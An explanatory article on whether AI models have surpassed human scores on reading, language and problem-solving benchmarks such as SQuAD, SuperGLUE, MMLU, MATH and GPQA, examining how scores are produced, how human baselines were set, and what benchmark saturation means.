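# Whether AI models have surpassed humans on reading, language and problem-solving benchmarks, and what saturation means for measurement

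## What the benchmarks ask and what "human performance" means

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks for language models (programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large amounts of text) mostly look like school exams. The model answers each question, and simple software checks its answer against the answer key, the list of answers the benchmark counts as correct. Benchmark builders often give some of the same questions to people and publish their score, called the human baseline, next to the models' scores. A model that equals the human baseline has reached human parity.

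Since 2018, models have passed the human baseline on one benchmark after another, first in reading comprehension and language understanding, and later in broad knowledge, mathematics and graduate science. News reports often describe this as AI "surpassing humans". To judge that description, readers need to know what the questions look like, how thousands of answers become one score, and which humans the baseline represents.

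### Reading comprehension: SQuAD and RACE

In a reading comprehension test, the model answers a question about a passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the best-known, built from 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small fees, wrote more than 100,000 questions and highlighted the answer to each in the text. For example, one passage states that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". A reader has to see that "under" introduces a cause here, not a place. The model answers by selecting a stretch of text rather than choosing from a list of options, and the passage always contains the answer, so the task is much narrower than reading in general. SQuAD 2.0, released in 2018, adds questions that the passage doesn't answer, so the model must also recognise when to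 give no answer.

*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) is a collection of nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions from real English exams that teachers in China wrote for pupils aged 12 to 18. In one story, a girl hands a letter back to the mailman, saying she cannot afford the postage. A stranger pays for her, and she then explains that she had already learned all the news she wanted from marks on the envelope. One question asks why she returned the letter. A careless reader picks the option about money, but the right answer is that she already knew what the letter contained, and no single sentence of the story puts it that way. By the team's count, about 59% of RACE questions need some reasoning, compared with about 20% in SQuAD. The English is simpler than in a newspaper because the pupils are learning it as a foreign language.

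### Language understanding: GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of small tests. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine tasks on English sentences or pairs of sentences, nearly all taken from datasets that researchers already used. In one task the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, in another whether a film review is favourable, and in another whether two questions posted on a website mean the same thing. Several tasks test entailment, which is whether one sentence follows from another.

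In one example from an entailment task that belongs to both collections, the first sentence says that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer. The second is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." The correct answer is that the second sentence does not follow from the first. Reeve did have a famous accident, but the first sentence doesn't imply it, so someone who answers from general knowledge gets the item wrong.

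Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) followed GLUE a year later with *SuperGLUE*, a harder collection of eight tasks. They kept the two hardest tasks from GLUE and added longer texts and new formats. In one new task, the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two places. For example, "board" means different things in "room and board" and in a sentence about nailing boards across windows. The team wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do and that the systems of 2019 could not. They tested candidate tasks on people and on BERT, a leading language model of the time, and dropped those that were too hard for people without long training or too easy for BERT. The gap between people and machines on the finished benchmark was therefore partly a result of how the tasks were selected. It shows where models were weak in 2019 but is a poor guide to how far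 they lagged in language generally.

### Knowledge and problem solving: MMLU, MATH and GPQA

The later benchmarks contain questions that many adults could not answer. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 four-option questions that students gathered from free online sources, including practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects at levels from elementary school to professional practice. Some test recall and others calculation. In one mathematics question, the test-taker is given exchange rates between made-up units (4 daps for 7 yaps, 5 yaps for 3 baps) and must work out how many daps equal 42 baps (the answer is 40).

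*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with no answer options to choose from. The problems are sorted into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, and 5,000 of them form the test set. In a typical easy problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to find how many different groups of two he can choose. Two yellows make one group and two different colours make six more, so the answer is 7. Most of the problems require a trick or insight of this sort and can't be solved by a standard school method alone.

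GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published, consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 four-option questions that experts in each field wrote to be "Google-proof". Skilled people from outside the field, with free use of the web, spent more than half an hour per question on average and still got most of them wrong. A score for "GPQA" often refers to a subset called Diamond, and Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, public code for running the test, uses only that subset. Diamond keeps the 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most of the outsiders missed, so each question is worth about half a percentage point. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) counts 93 Diamond questions in chemistry, 86 in physics and only 19 in biology.

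### How answers become a score

Multiple-choice tests are scored by accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly. Random guessing gives a score of about 25% on four-option tests such as MMLU and about 50% on balanced yes-or-no tests, so 55% is respectable on MMLU but barely better than guessing on a yes-or-no test.

Benchmarks with free-form answers need a rule for which answers count as the same. MATH uses exact match, in which software compares the model's final answer, which must be in a marked box, with the key. The software treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal and ignores whether a unit is included. It doesn't grade the working, so a sound argument with a slip at the end scores zero and a lucky guess scores full marks.

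On SQuAD, exact match is harsher, because two sensible readers may highlight slightly different stretches of text. Rajpurkar and colleagues report it alongside a more forgiving measure called F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. F1 combines precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the key) with recall (the share of the key's words that are in the answer). Suppose the key has "movement of the monsoon trough" and a model answers "monsoon trough". Exact match gives 0. For F1 the software ignores "the", which leaves four words in the key, and the model has supplied two of them and nothing else:

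F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

When the key lists several acceptable answers, a response is scored against the one it matches best. The monsoon phrases come from the SQuAD paper's account of where people lost marks. Most mismatches between people came from including or leaving out an extra phrase, and few were real disagreements about the answer. A model trained on tens of thousands of SQuAD answers can learn how much text the key usually includes, which can raise its score relative to people's even if it reads no better than they do.

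GLUE and SuperGLUE scores are averages over tasks, with each task weighted equally regardless of its size. Some tasks use measures other than accuracy, such as GLUE's grammar task, which uses a correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0 for uninformed guessing. A GLUE score of 85 therefore does not mean that the model answered 85% of the questions correctly, and a model can have a higher average than people while scoring lower than them on several tasks.

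### Who the human is

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes a careful human baseline, in which a large sample of people does the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample is representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Much past practice was less careful. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) complain that researchers in the field often estimate the human baseline "naively or vaguely" and treat it as a settled level for systems to beat. In the seven benchmarks above, "human" has several quite different meanings.

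"Human performance" can mean the performance of an ordinary crowdworker. One of the two human figures for MMLU comes from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who had no special knowledge of law or medicine. SQuAD's human baseline also comes from individual workers, with one worker's answer to each question scored against the answers of others.

"Human performance" can mean the majority answer of a group. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) had five crowdworkers answer each sampled GLUE question and took the majority answer as the human one. Most of SuperGLUE uses the same method. The majority answer is usually more accurate than the individual answers. If five people each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority answer will be right about 94% of the time. In practice, mistakes cluster on the hard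 questions, so the gain is smaller, but a baseline of this kind still measures a group and may be well above the score of its typical member.

For GPQA, the human is a domain expert who holds or is working towards a doctorate in the question's field. MMLU has two human figures, 34.5% for crowdworkers and 89.8% for experts, so a model that scores 60% is either above "human performance" or far below it, depending on which figure a writer uses. No expert sat the whole test. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the expert figure from the marks of top candidates in the real exams, and made an educated guess where they had no such marks. The figure therefore represents a hypothetical person who is near the top in all 57 subjects.

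"Expert" can also mean different things. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether the experts were first-year doctoral students or professors, or whether the test was open-book.

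Finally, "human performance" can mean the performance of the best person available. That was the standard in games: IBM's Deep Blue played the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and its Watson system played two star contestants of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Declerck and colleagues note that in language benchmarks, by contrast, the opponent is more often an anonymous worker. For MATH, the handful of university students who tried a sample of the problems ranged from one who dislikes mathematics to a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The "ceiling human performance" reported for RACE is the share of questions that the researchers judged to be unambiguous and to have a correct answer, rather than a score achieved by people taking the test.

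None of these choices is right for every purpose. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that human baselines can give the impression that there is a standard or average human capability. Sampling everyone would not fix this, because the sample would include babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, and AI would surpass the resulting baseline more easily than one set by healthy, educated adults.

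### Three claims that often run together

"AI beats humans at reading" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence: that a model's score is higher than the published human score, that the model is better than people at reading, or that the test is no longer useful for comparing models.

It is easy to check whether a model has beaten the published human score, but much harder to establish that it is better than people at the skill. The people and the model must have faced comparable questions under comparable conditions, the answer key must be right, and the score must reflect the skill. The last condition can fail because of contamination, which is the presence of benchmark questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. To avoid contamination, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses GPQA Diamond without printing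 or paraphrasing any of its questions. The condition can also fail because of a shortcut, a surface pattern that yields the right answer without the skill being tested, as when a program can guess whether one sentence follows from another after seeing only the second. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

A benchmark can lack construct validity even when nobody has cheated and every answer in the key is correct. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that GLUE and SuperGLUE missed important parts of language understanding, because models had matched or passed the human baselines on both but were still, in the researchers' view, well below people at understanding language overall.

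A benchmark is saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and their scores are too close to tell them apart reliably. The ceiling is the highest score possible in practice, often below 100% because some answers in the key are wrong. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) deliberately leaves the human baseline out of its definition of saturation, noting that models above the human level may still be clearly distinguishable from one another. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives the example of optimisation problems, such as making a numerical program run faster, where a model can match the best human solution and still have plenty of room to improve.

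Suppose two benchmarks have 2,000 questions each. On either one, two equally good models can easily score one percentage point apart by chance, but they will rarely score four points apart.

| Invented scores (%) | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 97 | 96 |
| Human baseline | 80 | 95.5 |
| Model A | 91 | 95.1 |
| Model B | 87 | 94.9 |
| Model C | 83 | 94.6 |
| Do the models beat the human baseline? | Yes, all three | No |
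| Is the benchmark saturated? | No | Yes |

All three models score above the human baseline on X, but their scores still differ enough to rank them, and the best model could gain another six points. No model has reached the baseline on Y, yet the test can no longer distinguish them reliably, because the gaps between their scores could be due to chance and the ceiling is less than a point away. Suppose the baseline of 80 on X came from crowdworkers, and specialists later took the test and scored 93. All three models would then be below the human baseline, though their answers hadn't changed, and X would be just as useful for comparing them as before.

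## Which human scores have been passed, and how the model scores were produced

Models have now scored above at least one published human figure on all seven of the benchmarks described above. This first happened on SQuAD in January 2018, and models passed the expert scores on GPQA Diamond in late 2024. But the model scores come from very different procedures. In 2019, researchers had usually trained a system on hundreds or thousands of solved examples of the exact task they tested it on. In 2023, GPT-4's prompts included five sample questions before each new one. Some later headline scores combine 32 or even 1,000 attempts at every question. A change of procedure alone can move a model's score by one point to more than twenty, which is often more than its lead over people.

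### Systems trained on one task, 2018 to 2022

In January 2018, Microsoft and Alibaba passed the human baseline on the original SQuAD with systems trained for that one test. Stanford University, where SQuAD began, keeps the test questions secret, runs every submitted system on them and posts the dated results on a public leaderboard. A Microsoft system dated 3 January scored 82.650% on exact match, against 82.304% for people. An Alibaba system dated 5 January scored 82.440%, a lead over people of about one question in 700. Fortune ran Bloomberg's story on Alibaba's result under the headline *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018).

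On F1, which gives partial credit, people were still well ahead of both systems, with 91.2 against 88.5 for Microsoft and 88.6 for Alibaba. No system passed the human F1 score until 26 September 2018, when another Microsoft entry reached 91.7. For most of that year, then, whether machines had passed people on SQuAD depended on the measure used. The long delay suggests that the early lead came partly from the systems' practice at matching the usual length of the key's answers. Full Fact (2018), a British fact-checking organisation, checked the headlines and rejected the claim that computers were getting better than people at reading. It quoted SQuAD's creator, who said that "even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder".

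Both January entries were ensembles, meaning the developers trained several models and combined their answers. Microsoft's best single model that day scored 79.9%, more than two points below the human score. By May, single models had passed the human exact-match score. In October, Google's BERT beat the human scores on both measures, both as an ensemble and as a single model.

BERT also changed how researchers built such systems. They started with a model already trained on a large amount of general text, then fine-tuned it by continuing the training on solved examples of one task. For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each task, with up to ten passes through that task's training examples. The number of examples ranged from 250 for one entailment task to about 101,000 for filling in missing names in news stories. A high score from such a system shows what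 a model can do after extended training on one format.

Systems using this method soon passed more human scores. SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, was difficult at first. In May 2018, one system that had scored 78.6% on the original SQuAD scored only 63.4% on the new version. On 20 March 2019, an ensemble from the Harbin Institute of Technology and iFLYTEK reached 87.1% exact match, compared with 86.8% for people, and beat the human F1 score by 0.02 points. The best entries of 2021 scored 90.9% on SQuAD 2.0 and 90.6% on the original.

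On GLUE, the best system scored 88.4 by early July 2019, against 87.1 for people. BERT had scored 80.2 less than a year earlier. Wang and colleagues point out that the leading systems outscored people on only four of the nine tasks. They also describe an extra set of sentence pairs, not counted in the GLUE average, which experts wrote to test particular features of language such as double negation. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people scored 0.80 on this set and the best model 0.42.

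A Microsoft model passed the human score on SuperGLUE about a year and a half after the benchmark's launch in May 2019. At launch, the best of its creators' own systems scored 71.5, against 89.8 for people. The Microsoft model, described in *DeBERTa* (2020), had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and reached 89.9 on 29 December 2020. An ensemble of such models had 90.3 by 6 January 2021. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey from Stanford, warned that passing the human average did not mean passing people on every task.

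The single DeBERTa model that first passed the human average scored higher than people on three of the eight tasks and lower on five. Most of its advantage came from a lead of about nine points on MultiRC, in which a system marks each proposed answer to a question about a paragraph as true or false. On the other seven tasks, people averaged 93.1 and DeBERTa 91.9.

Whether DeBERTa scores above the human level also depends on which tasks are counted. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) divides each of DeBERTa's scores by the human score on the same task and takes the geometric mean of these ratios, which gives less weight to one very large lead. The result is 0.987, where 1 is the human level. This calculation includes two diagnostic sets that the official average leaves out, and DeBERTa did badly on both. On the eight official tasks alone, the same ratios average about 1.01, so the kind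 of mean makes little difference.

Declerck and colleagues give the scores, as of 2023, of the five leading systems on SuperGLUE's eight tasks and two diagnostic sets. The table shows the highest score among the five on each task and diagnostic set, so no single system achieved all of them.

| Part of SuperGLUE | What the system must do | Best system | People | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 92.4 | 89.0 | System |
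| CB | Judge whether a statement follows from a short text | 98.6 | 95.8 | System |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect | 99.4 | 100.0 | People |
| MultiRC | Mark proposed answers about a paragraph true or false | 89.6 | 81.8 | System |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name in a news story | 96.4 | 91.7 | System |
| RTE | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 96.0 | 93.6 | System |
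| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same meaning twice | 77.7 | 80.0 | People |
| WSC | Work out whom a pronoun refers to | 98.6 | 100.0 | People |
| AX-g (diagnostic) | Give the same answer when only a pronoun's gender changes | 100.0 | 99.3 | System |
| AX-b (diagnostic) | Judge entailment across many features of language | 72.9 | 76.6 | People |

By this count, systems lead on six of the ten parts, but one of those leads is almost certainly meaningless. Vega v2 has the perfect score on AX-g, but it scored −0.4 on AX-b, where blind guessing gives about 0. Wang and colleagues had warned that a system can get 100 on AX-g by giving the same answer every time, and one of their simplest baselines had exactly these two scores. The next best system on AX-g scored 96.1, which is below the human score. Systems therefore had a meaningful lead on five parts and people led on the other five, while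 seven systems ranked above people on the overall average.

The human entry ranked even lower on the other leaderboards of this period. Declerck and colleagues found it 21st on RACE (almost 20 points behind the best system), 23rd on GLUE and 30th on SQuAD 2.0.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in late 2022, to respond to requests of every sort and did not fine-tune it for these tests. Declerck and colleagues collect its scores on five SuperGLUE tasks, all of them below the human scores: 86.8 on BoolQ, 89.3 on CB, 85.2 on RTE, 64.6 on WiC and 58.0 on COPA. Each COPA question has two options, so 58 is not far above the 50 expected from guessing, while people scored 100. In early 2023, the AI system best known to the public was still worse than people at tests that specialised systems had passed two years earlier.

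Different models produced those two sets of scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) comes closer, because it tests DeBERTa without fine-tuning. The largest DeBERTa averaged 68.4 on SuperGLUE when given only a few solved examples before each question, more than 20 points below its fine-tuned score. Most of the gap between an ordinary score and the "superhuman" one therefore came from fine-tuning on the tasks.

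### General models with a few examples, 2022 to 2023

The DeBERTa experiment used few-shot prompting, which became the usual way of testing large general models. The tester puts a few solved questions into the prompt (the text that the model receives), followed by the question to be answered. MMLU tests usually use five examples, hence "5-shot". The model's parameters don't change, so the examples can show it the format but teach it very little about law or medicine. This is closer to a person sitting an exam after looking at a sample paper.

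Scores on MMLU rose faster than expert forecasters had predicted. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla, which scored 67.6% with five examples in March 2022. The forecasters had expected the best score to be 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla's score was almost double the 34.5% that MMLU's crowdworkers achieved, but still 22 points below the estimate for human experts. It scored above 90% in four subjects, including sociology and international law, but did worse than DeepMind's previous model in college mathematics and formal logic.

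A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave a 5-shot score of 86.4%, about three points below the expert estimate. The best earlier score by any method was 75.2%. In the report, GPT-4 also beat the best specialised systems on six of seven benchmarks. The exception was DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic, where a specialised system scored 88.4 and GPT-4 scored 80.9. A general model given a handful of examples could now usually beat a system tuned for the test, which had not been true of ChatGPT a few months earlier.

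The two methods were not always separate. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The comparison lists this as a few-shot result, but that label describes only the prompt, not the training. OpenAI says in a note that it included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's training data, so the model had trained on problems of the same type, though not on the test questions.

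OpenAI also gave GPT-4 a range of exams designed for people and compared its scores with those of human candidates. The results varied too widely to be summed up by a single phrase such as "human level". GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. On the verbal part of the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools, it was near the 99th percentile. But it was between the 8th and 22nd percentiles in Advanced Placement English literature and between the 6th and 12th on the AMC 10, a mathematics competition for high-school pupils.

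### Chain of thought and voting: the case of Gemini Ultra

Two techniques raise a model's score without further training. The first is chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. On a multi-step problem, this lets it use each step in producing the next, instead of having to produce the result at once. The second is voting, in which the tester has the model answer the same question many times, with some randomness so that the reasoning differs, and takes the most common answer. As with a majority answer from crowdworkers, this helps because unrelated mistakes rarely lead to the same wrong answer.

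In December 2023, Google announced that its model Gemini Ultra was the first to outperform human experts on MMLU. The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), lists the model's score as 90.04%, against the expert estimate of 89.8%. The same table lists a score of 83.7%, six points below the experts, when the model was given the customary five examples.

The higher figure comes from a procedure that Google calls uncertainty-routed chain of thought. For each question, the steps are:

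1. The model answers 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. Software counts the answers. If the share of the most common one is above a set threshold, that answer stands.
3. If the share is below the threshold, the software discards all 32 attempts and uses the answer that the model rates most probable when it responds directly, without written reasoning.

Suppose the threshold is 60%. If 25 of the 32 attempts end in option B, the model's answer is B. If 12 end in B, 11 in C and 9 in D, no option reaches the threshold, so Google uses the direct answer instead. Google chose each model's threshold using a separate set of questions, not the test itself.

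In an appendix to the report, Gemini Ultra scored 84.0% with direct answers, 85.0% with 32 votes alone, and 90.0% with the fallback rule added. Plain voting and the full procedure give the same answer wherever the votes agree strongly, so the last five points must come entirely from the questions on which they split. If those made up a fifth of the test, the direct answer would have to be right on them about 25 percentage points more often than the most common answer. In the same appendix, GPT-4 scored 84.2% with direct answers and 87.3% with the full procedure, and all of that gain came from voting alone. A method can therefore add six points to one model's score and three to another's, and a developer who tries several methods will naturally report the one that suits its own model.

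Whether Gemini Ultra or GPT-4 ranks higher also depends on the method. Gemini Ultra leads 90.0% to 87.3% when both use the full procedure, but GPT-4 leads 86.4% to 83.7% when both get five examples. On its public web page for Gemini, Google compared Gemini Ultra's 90.0% from the full procedure with GPT-4's 86.4% from five examples, and noted that the prompting techniques differed.

The 90% is a legitimate score, because Google disclosed the method and anyone willing to pay for 32 attempts per question could have used it. But the claim about experts holds only for that procedure, and by a quarter of a point. The expert figure is even less certain, because it is an estimate that Hendrycks and colleagues based, where they could, on the 95th-percentile marks of candidates who had sat their exams once.

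Voting and prompting raised scores much less on the hardest problems. On MATH, Gemini Ultra scored 53.2% and GPT-4 scored 52.9%, both with four examples in the prompt. *ChatGLM* (2024) lists 64.3% for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 73.4% for the April 2024 version. On GPQA, where guessing gives 25%, the original GPT-4 scored 35.7% and the April 2024 version scored 49.3%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released that spring, scored 50.4%.

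### Reasoning models, 2024 to 2025

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely known model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, called a reasoning model. In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts are scored, and it becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Earlier models wrote a chain of thought when prompted, mostly imitating the worked solutions in their training text. The new training rewarded whatever reasoning led to a right answer.

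OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its method when it released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. As Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) explains, the method compares groups of the model's own outputs against fixed rules. In outline, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem whose final answer is known, and a program gives each attempt 1 point if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes an attempt more or less likely according to how it did relative to the group:

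advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to use the reasoning in the four right attempts and less likely to use the reasoning in the rest. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method needs a known answer to each problem but not a written-out solution, so it suits mathematics, programming and exam-style science. Benchmark scores then rose fastest in those same subjects.

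One of those benchmarks is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-problem exam for high-school students who did well in an earlier round. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Researchers usually combine the year's two exams, so one problem is worth about 3.3 percentage points. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning alone had raised the 2024 AIME score of an experimental version of its model from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's answers also grew much longer during training, without any instruction to write more.

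Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. A developer can increase it by letting the model reason for longer or make more attempts. In a graph from OpenAI's launch material for o1, accuracy on the AIME rose by about the same amount each time the computation per problem doubled. Each further gain therefore required twice as much additional computation as the one before.

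OpenAI also gave separate scores for single and repeated attempts. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems on a single attempt (a measure known as pass@1), or an average of 11.1 out of 15. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model without such training, solved 12%. With a vote over 64 attempts, o1 reached 83%. With 1,000 attempts per problem and a second program trained to pick the best, it reached 93%, or 13.9 problems. OpenAI remarked that this last score would place o1 among the top 500 students in the country, but a student has only one attempt.

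On GPQA Diamond, voting barely changed o1's score, which was 77.3% on a single try and 78.0% with 64 votes. It raised GPT-4o's score from 50.6% to 56.1%. The 27-point difference between their single-try scores came from o1's training and the longer reasoning it produced. Because this progress in late 2024 did not depend on combining attempts, it is more solid than Gemini's result on MMLU.

At the same time, o1 became the first of OpenAI's models to pass the 90% that an olympiad gold medallist had scored on MATH. It got 94.8% on a single try, against 60.3% for GPT-4o. The medallist was one of several students who had tried a sample of the problems. Another, who dislikes mathematics, got about 40%, which GPT-4 had passed in 2023.

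When AI models first surpassed human experts on GPQA Diamond depends on which experts set the baseline. OpenAI recruited experts with doctorates, who scored 69.7%, and announced in September 2024 that o1 was the first model to surpass them. Stanford HAI uses a baseline of 81.2%, from the experts who checked the questions when the benchmark was made. o1 fell short of that baseline, and the first model to pass it was OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% when OpenAI previewed it in late 2024. The version of o3 released in April 2025 scored 83.3% without tools, only about four questions out of 198 above the baseline.

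Stanford HAI reports that models that reasoned step by step also did better on LongBench v2, a set of hard questions about very long documents, than models that answered at once. The best model scored 57.7%, while human experts with 15 minutes per question scored 53.7%. The time limit probably held the experts back, since a person can't read a book-length document in 15 minutes.

### The position in 2026

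People often cite a chart in the *AI Index Report 2026* as evidence that AI has overtaken humans. The chart covers eleven benchmarks from 2012 to 2025, including SQuAD 2.0, SuperGLUE, MMLU, MATH, the AIME, GPQA Diamond and MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images such as diagrams. For each benchmark, it shows the best model's score each year as a percentage of that benchmark's human baseline. Stanford HAI concludes that leading systems now meet or exceed the human level on ImageNet (a test of recognising objects in photographs), SuperGLUE and MMLU, and have reached or approached it on GPQA Diamond, MMMU and the AIME.

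The chart gives a fair picture of the direction and speed of change, but it is easy to misread for two reasons. First, its single human line represents crowdworkers on some benchmarks and specialists on others. Gemini Ultra's 90.04% on MMLU appears as 100.3% when the baseline is the estimated expert score, but would appear as 261% if the baseline were the crowdworkers' score. Second, the baseline limits how high a curve can go. A perfect score would appear as 111% on MMLU and 123% on GPQA Diamond, so a higher curve needn't mean a larger advantage over people.

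The scores come from leaderboards, public repositories and companies' own announcements, and Stanford HAI assumes that company-reported scores are accurate. It also warns that unusual prompting makes models hard to compare, and that independent testers have sometimes found lower scores than developers reported. The chart doesn't show whether each score comes from one attempt or many.

On GPQA Diamond, the best average accuracy in 2025 was 93%, nearly 12 points above the expert baseline. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 100% on the 2025 AIME problems. Models have scored above 90% on both MMLU and MATH since o1, which scored 92.3% on MMLU on a single try. The highest average on SuperGLUE is still close to Vega v2's 91.3 from October 2022, because developers of general models rarely submit them to the benchmark.

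In early 2026, the gap between the best model and human scores was smallest on MMMU. When the test was new, Gemini Ultra held the record with 59.4%, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini*. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 88.2%, against 88.6% for the best human expert. Companies have released several stronger models since then, so all of these figures are better read as a minimum for late 2026 than as the current record.

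The same caution applies to tests on which people were ahead. In OSWorld, a model operates a computer to complete everyday tasks. The best model score rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within six points of the human score, and at that pace the gap may well have closed by now. Video-MMMU consists of questions about educational videos, and Stanford HAI reports that no model had reached the human score of 74.4%. The best model listed scored 66%, but the list includes none of the leading models of late 2025, so it is weak evidence that people were ahead even then.

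People had their clearest lead on ClockBench, a seemingly easier task that asks models to read the time from pictures of 180 analogue clocks. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.4, was right 50.6% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. When people misread a clock, they were typically off by three minutes, while models were off by one to three hours.

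## Checking the human score

The way people are tested can change a published human score by more than the gap between people and a model. On SuperGLUE, several of the human scores are based on just 100 questions, too few to settle the small differences at the top of the leaderboard. The best human score on MATH comes from 20 problems. People cite a figure of about 90% for experts on Humanity's Last Exam, a newer and much harder test, without identifying who took it. The expert scores on GPQA Diamond have weaknesses too, but the best models now exceed them by a wide margin.

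### What to ask of a human baseline

Five questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Who took the test, and how did the researchers find them?
2. How many people took part, and how many questions did they answer?
3. Did people and models get the same questions in the same format?
4. What time, tools, training and pay did people have?
5. Did the researchers average people's answers, take a majority vote or keep the best attempt?

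Developers who follow the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* must also describe how the human test differed from the model's. If they have no human baseline, they must explain why and offer another point of comparison.

Published papers often don't answer these questions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduce benchmarks for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about an image. Only 49 of the papers have a human baseline, and 28 of those 49 omit the number of participants. One paper gives a time limit and one gives the screen resolution. Without these details, nobody can check whether the studies were done carefully, though the team points out that the omissions don't prove carelessness.

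Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They recruited 100 people online to answer two-option questions about images, 960 in all, from ten existing benchmarks. The image stayed up either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too brief for the eyes to move, or for as long as the person wanted. The question appeared either before the image or only after it. Accuracy was 66.9% when people glimpsed the image and then saw the question, and 81.0% when they saw the question first and could look for as long as they wanted. On one benchmark the difference was 24 points. Of the 20 models the team tested on the same questions, 13 beat the lower human score and 6 beat the higher one.

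Human scores also shifted under changes less extreme than an 80-millisecond glimpse, which few researchers would choose for a baseline. When people had unlimited time, seeing the question in advance raised their scores by 5.2 points. In a separate study with 33 people, restoring the original answer options, up to five per question, lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points.

People can do better than they did in the best of the four conditions. One benchmark in the set, V\*, consists of questions about small details in large images, and its creators published a human score of 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants got at most 60.6%, on easier two-option versions of a sample of the questions. They saw each image at a fixed size, at most 6.7 inches wide, and couldn't zoom in. A model that scored 80% on V\* would be far above or far below people, depending on which human score was used.

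### Where the SuperGLUE and SQuAD scores came from

Declerck and colleagues traced the human scores on SuperGLUE and SQuAD to the people who produced them. Their most serious complaint about SuperGLUE is that people answered only a sample of the questions on seven of its ten parts, while systems answered all of them.

| Part of SuperGLUE | Questions people answered | Questions in the test set | Pay per hour |
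|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 | 3,245 | $23.75 |
| CB | 100 | 250 | $23.75 |
| COPA | 100 | 500 | $23.75 |
| WSC | 146 | 146 | $23.75 |
| RTE | 500 | 3,000 | $17 |
| WiC | 300 | 1,400 | Not stated |
| MultiRC | 166 | 166 | Not stated |
| ReCoRD | 10,000 | 10,000 | $3.60 |
| AX-b (diagnostic) | 100 | 1,104 | $23.75 |
| AX-g (diagnostic) | 100 | 356 | $23.75 |

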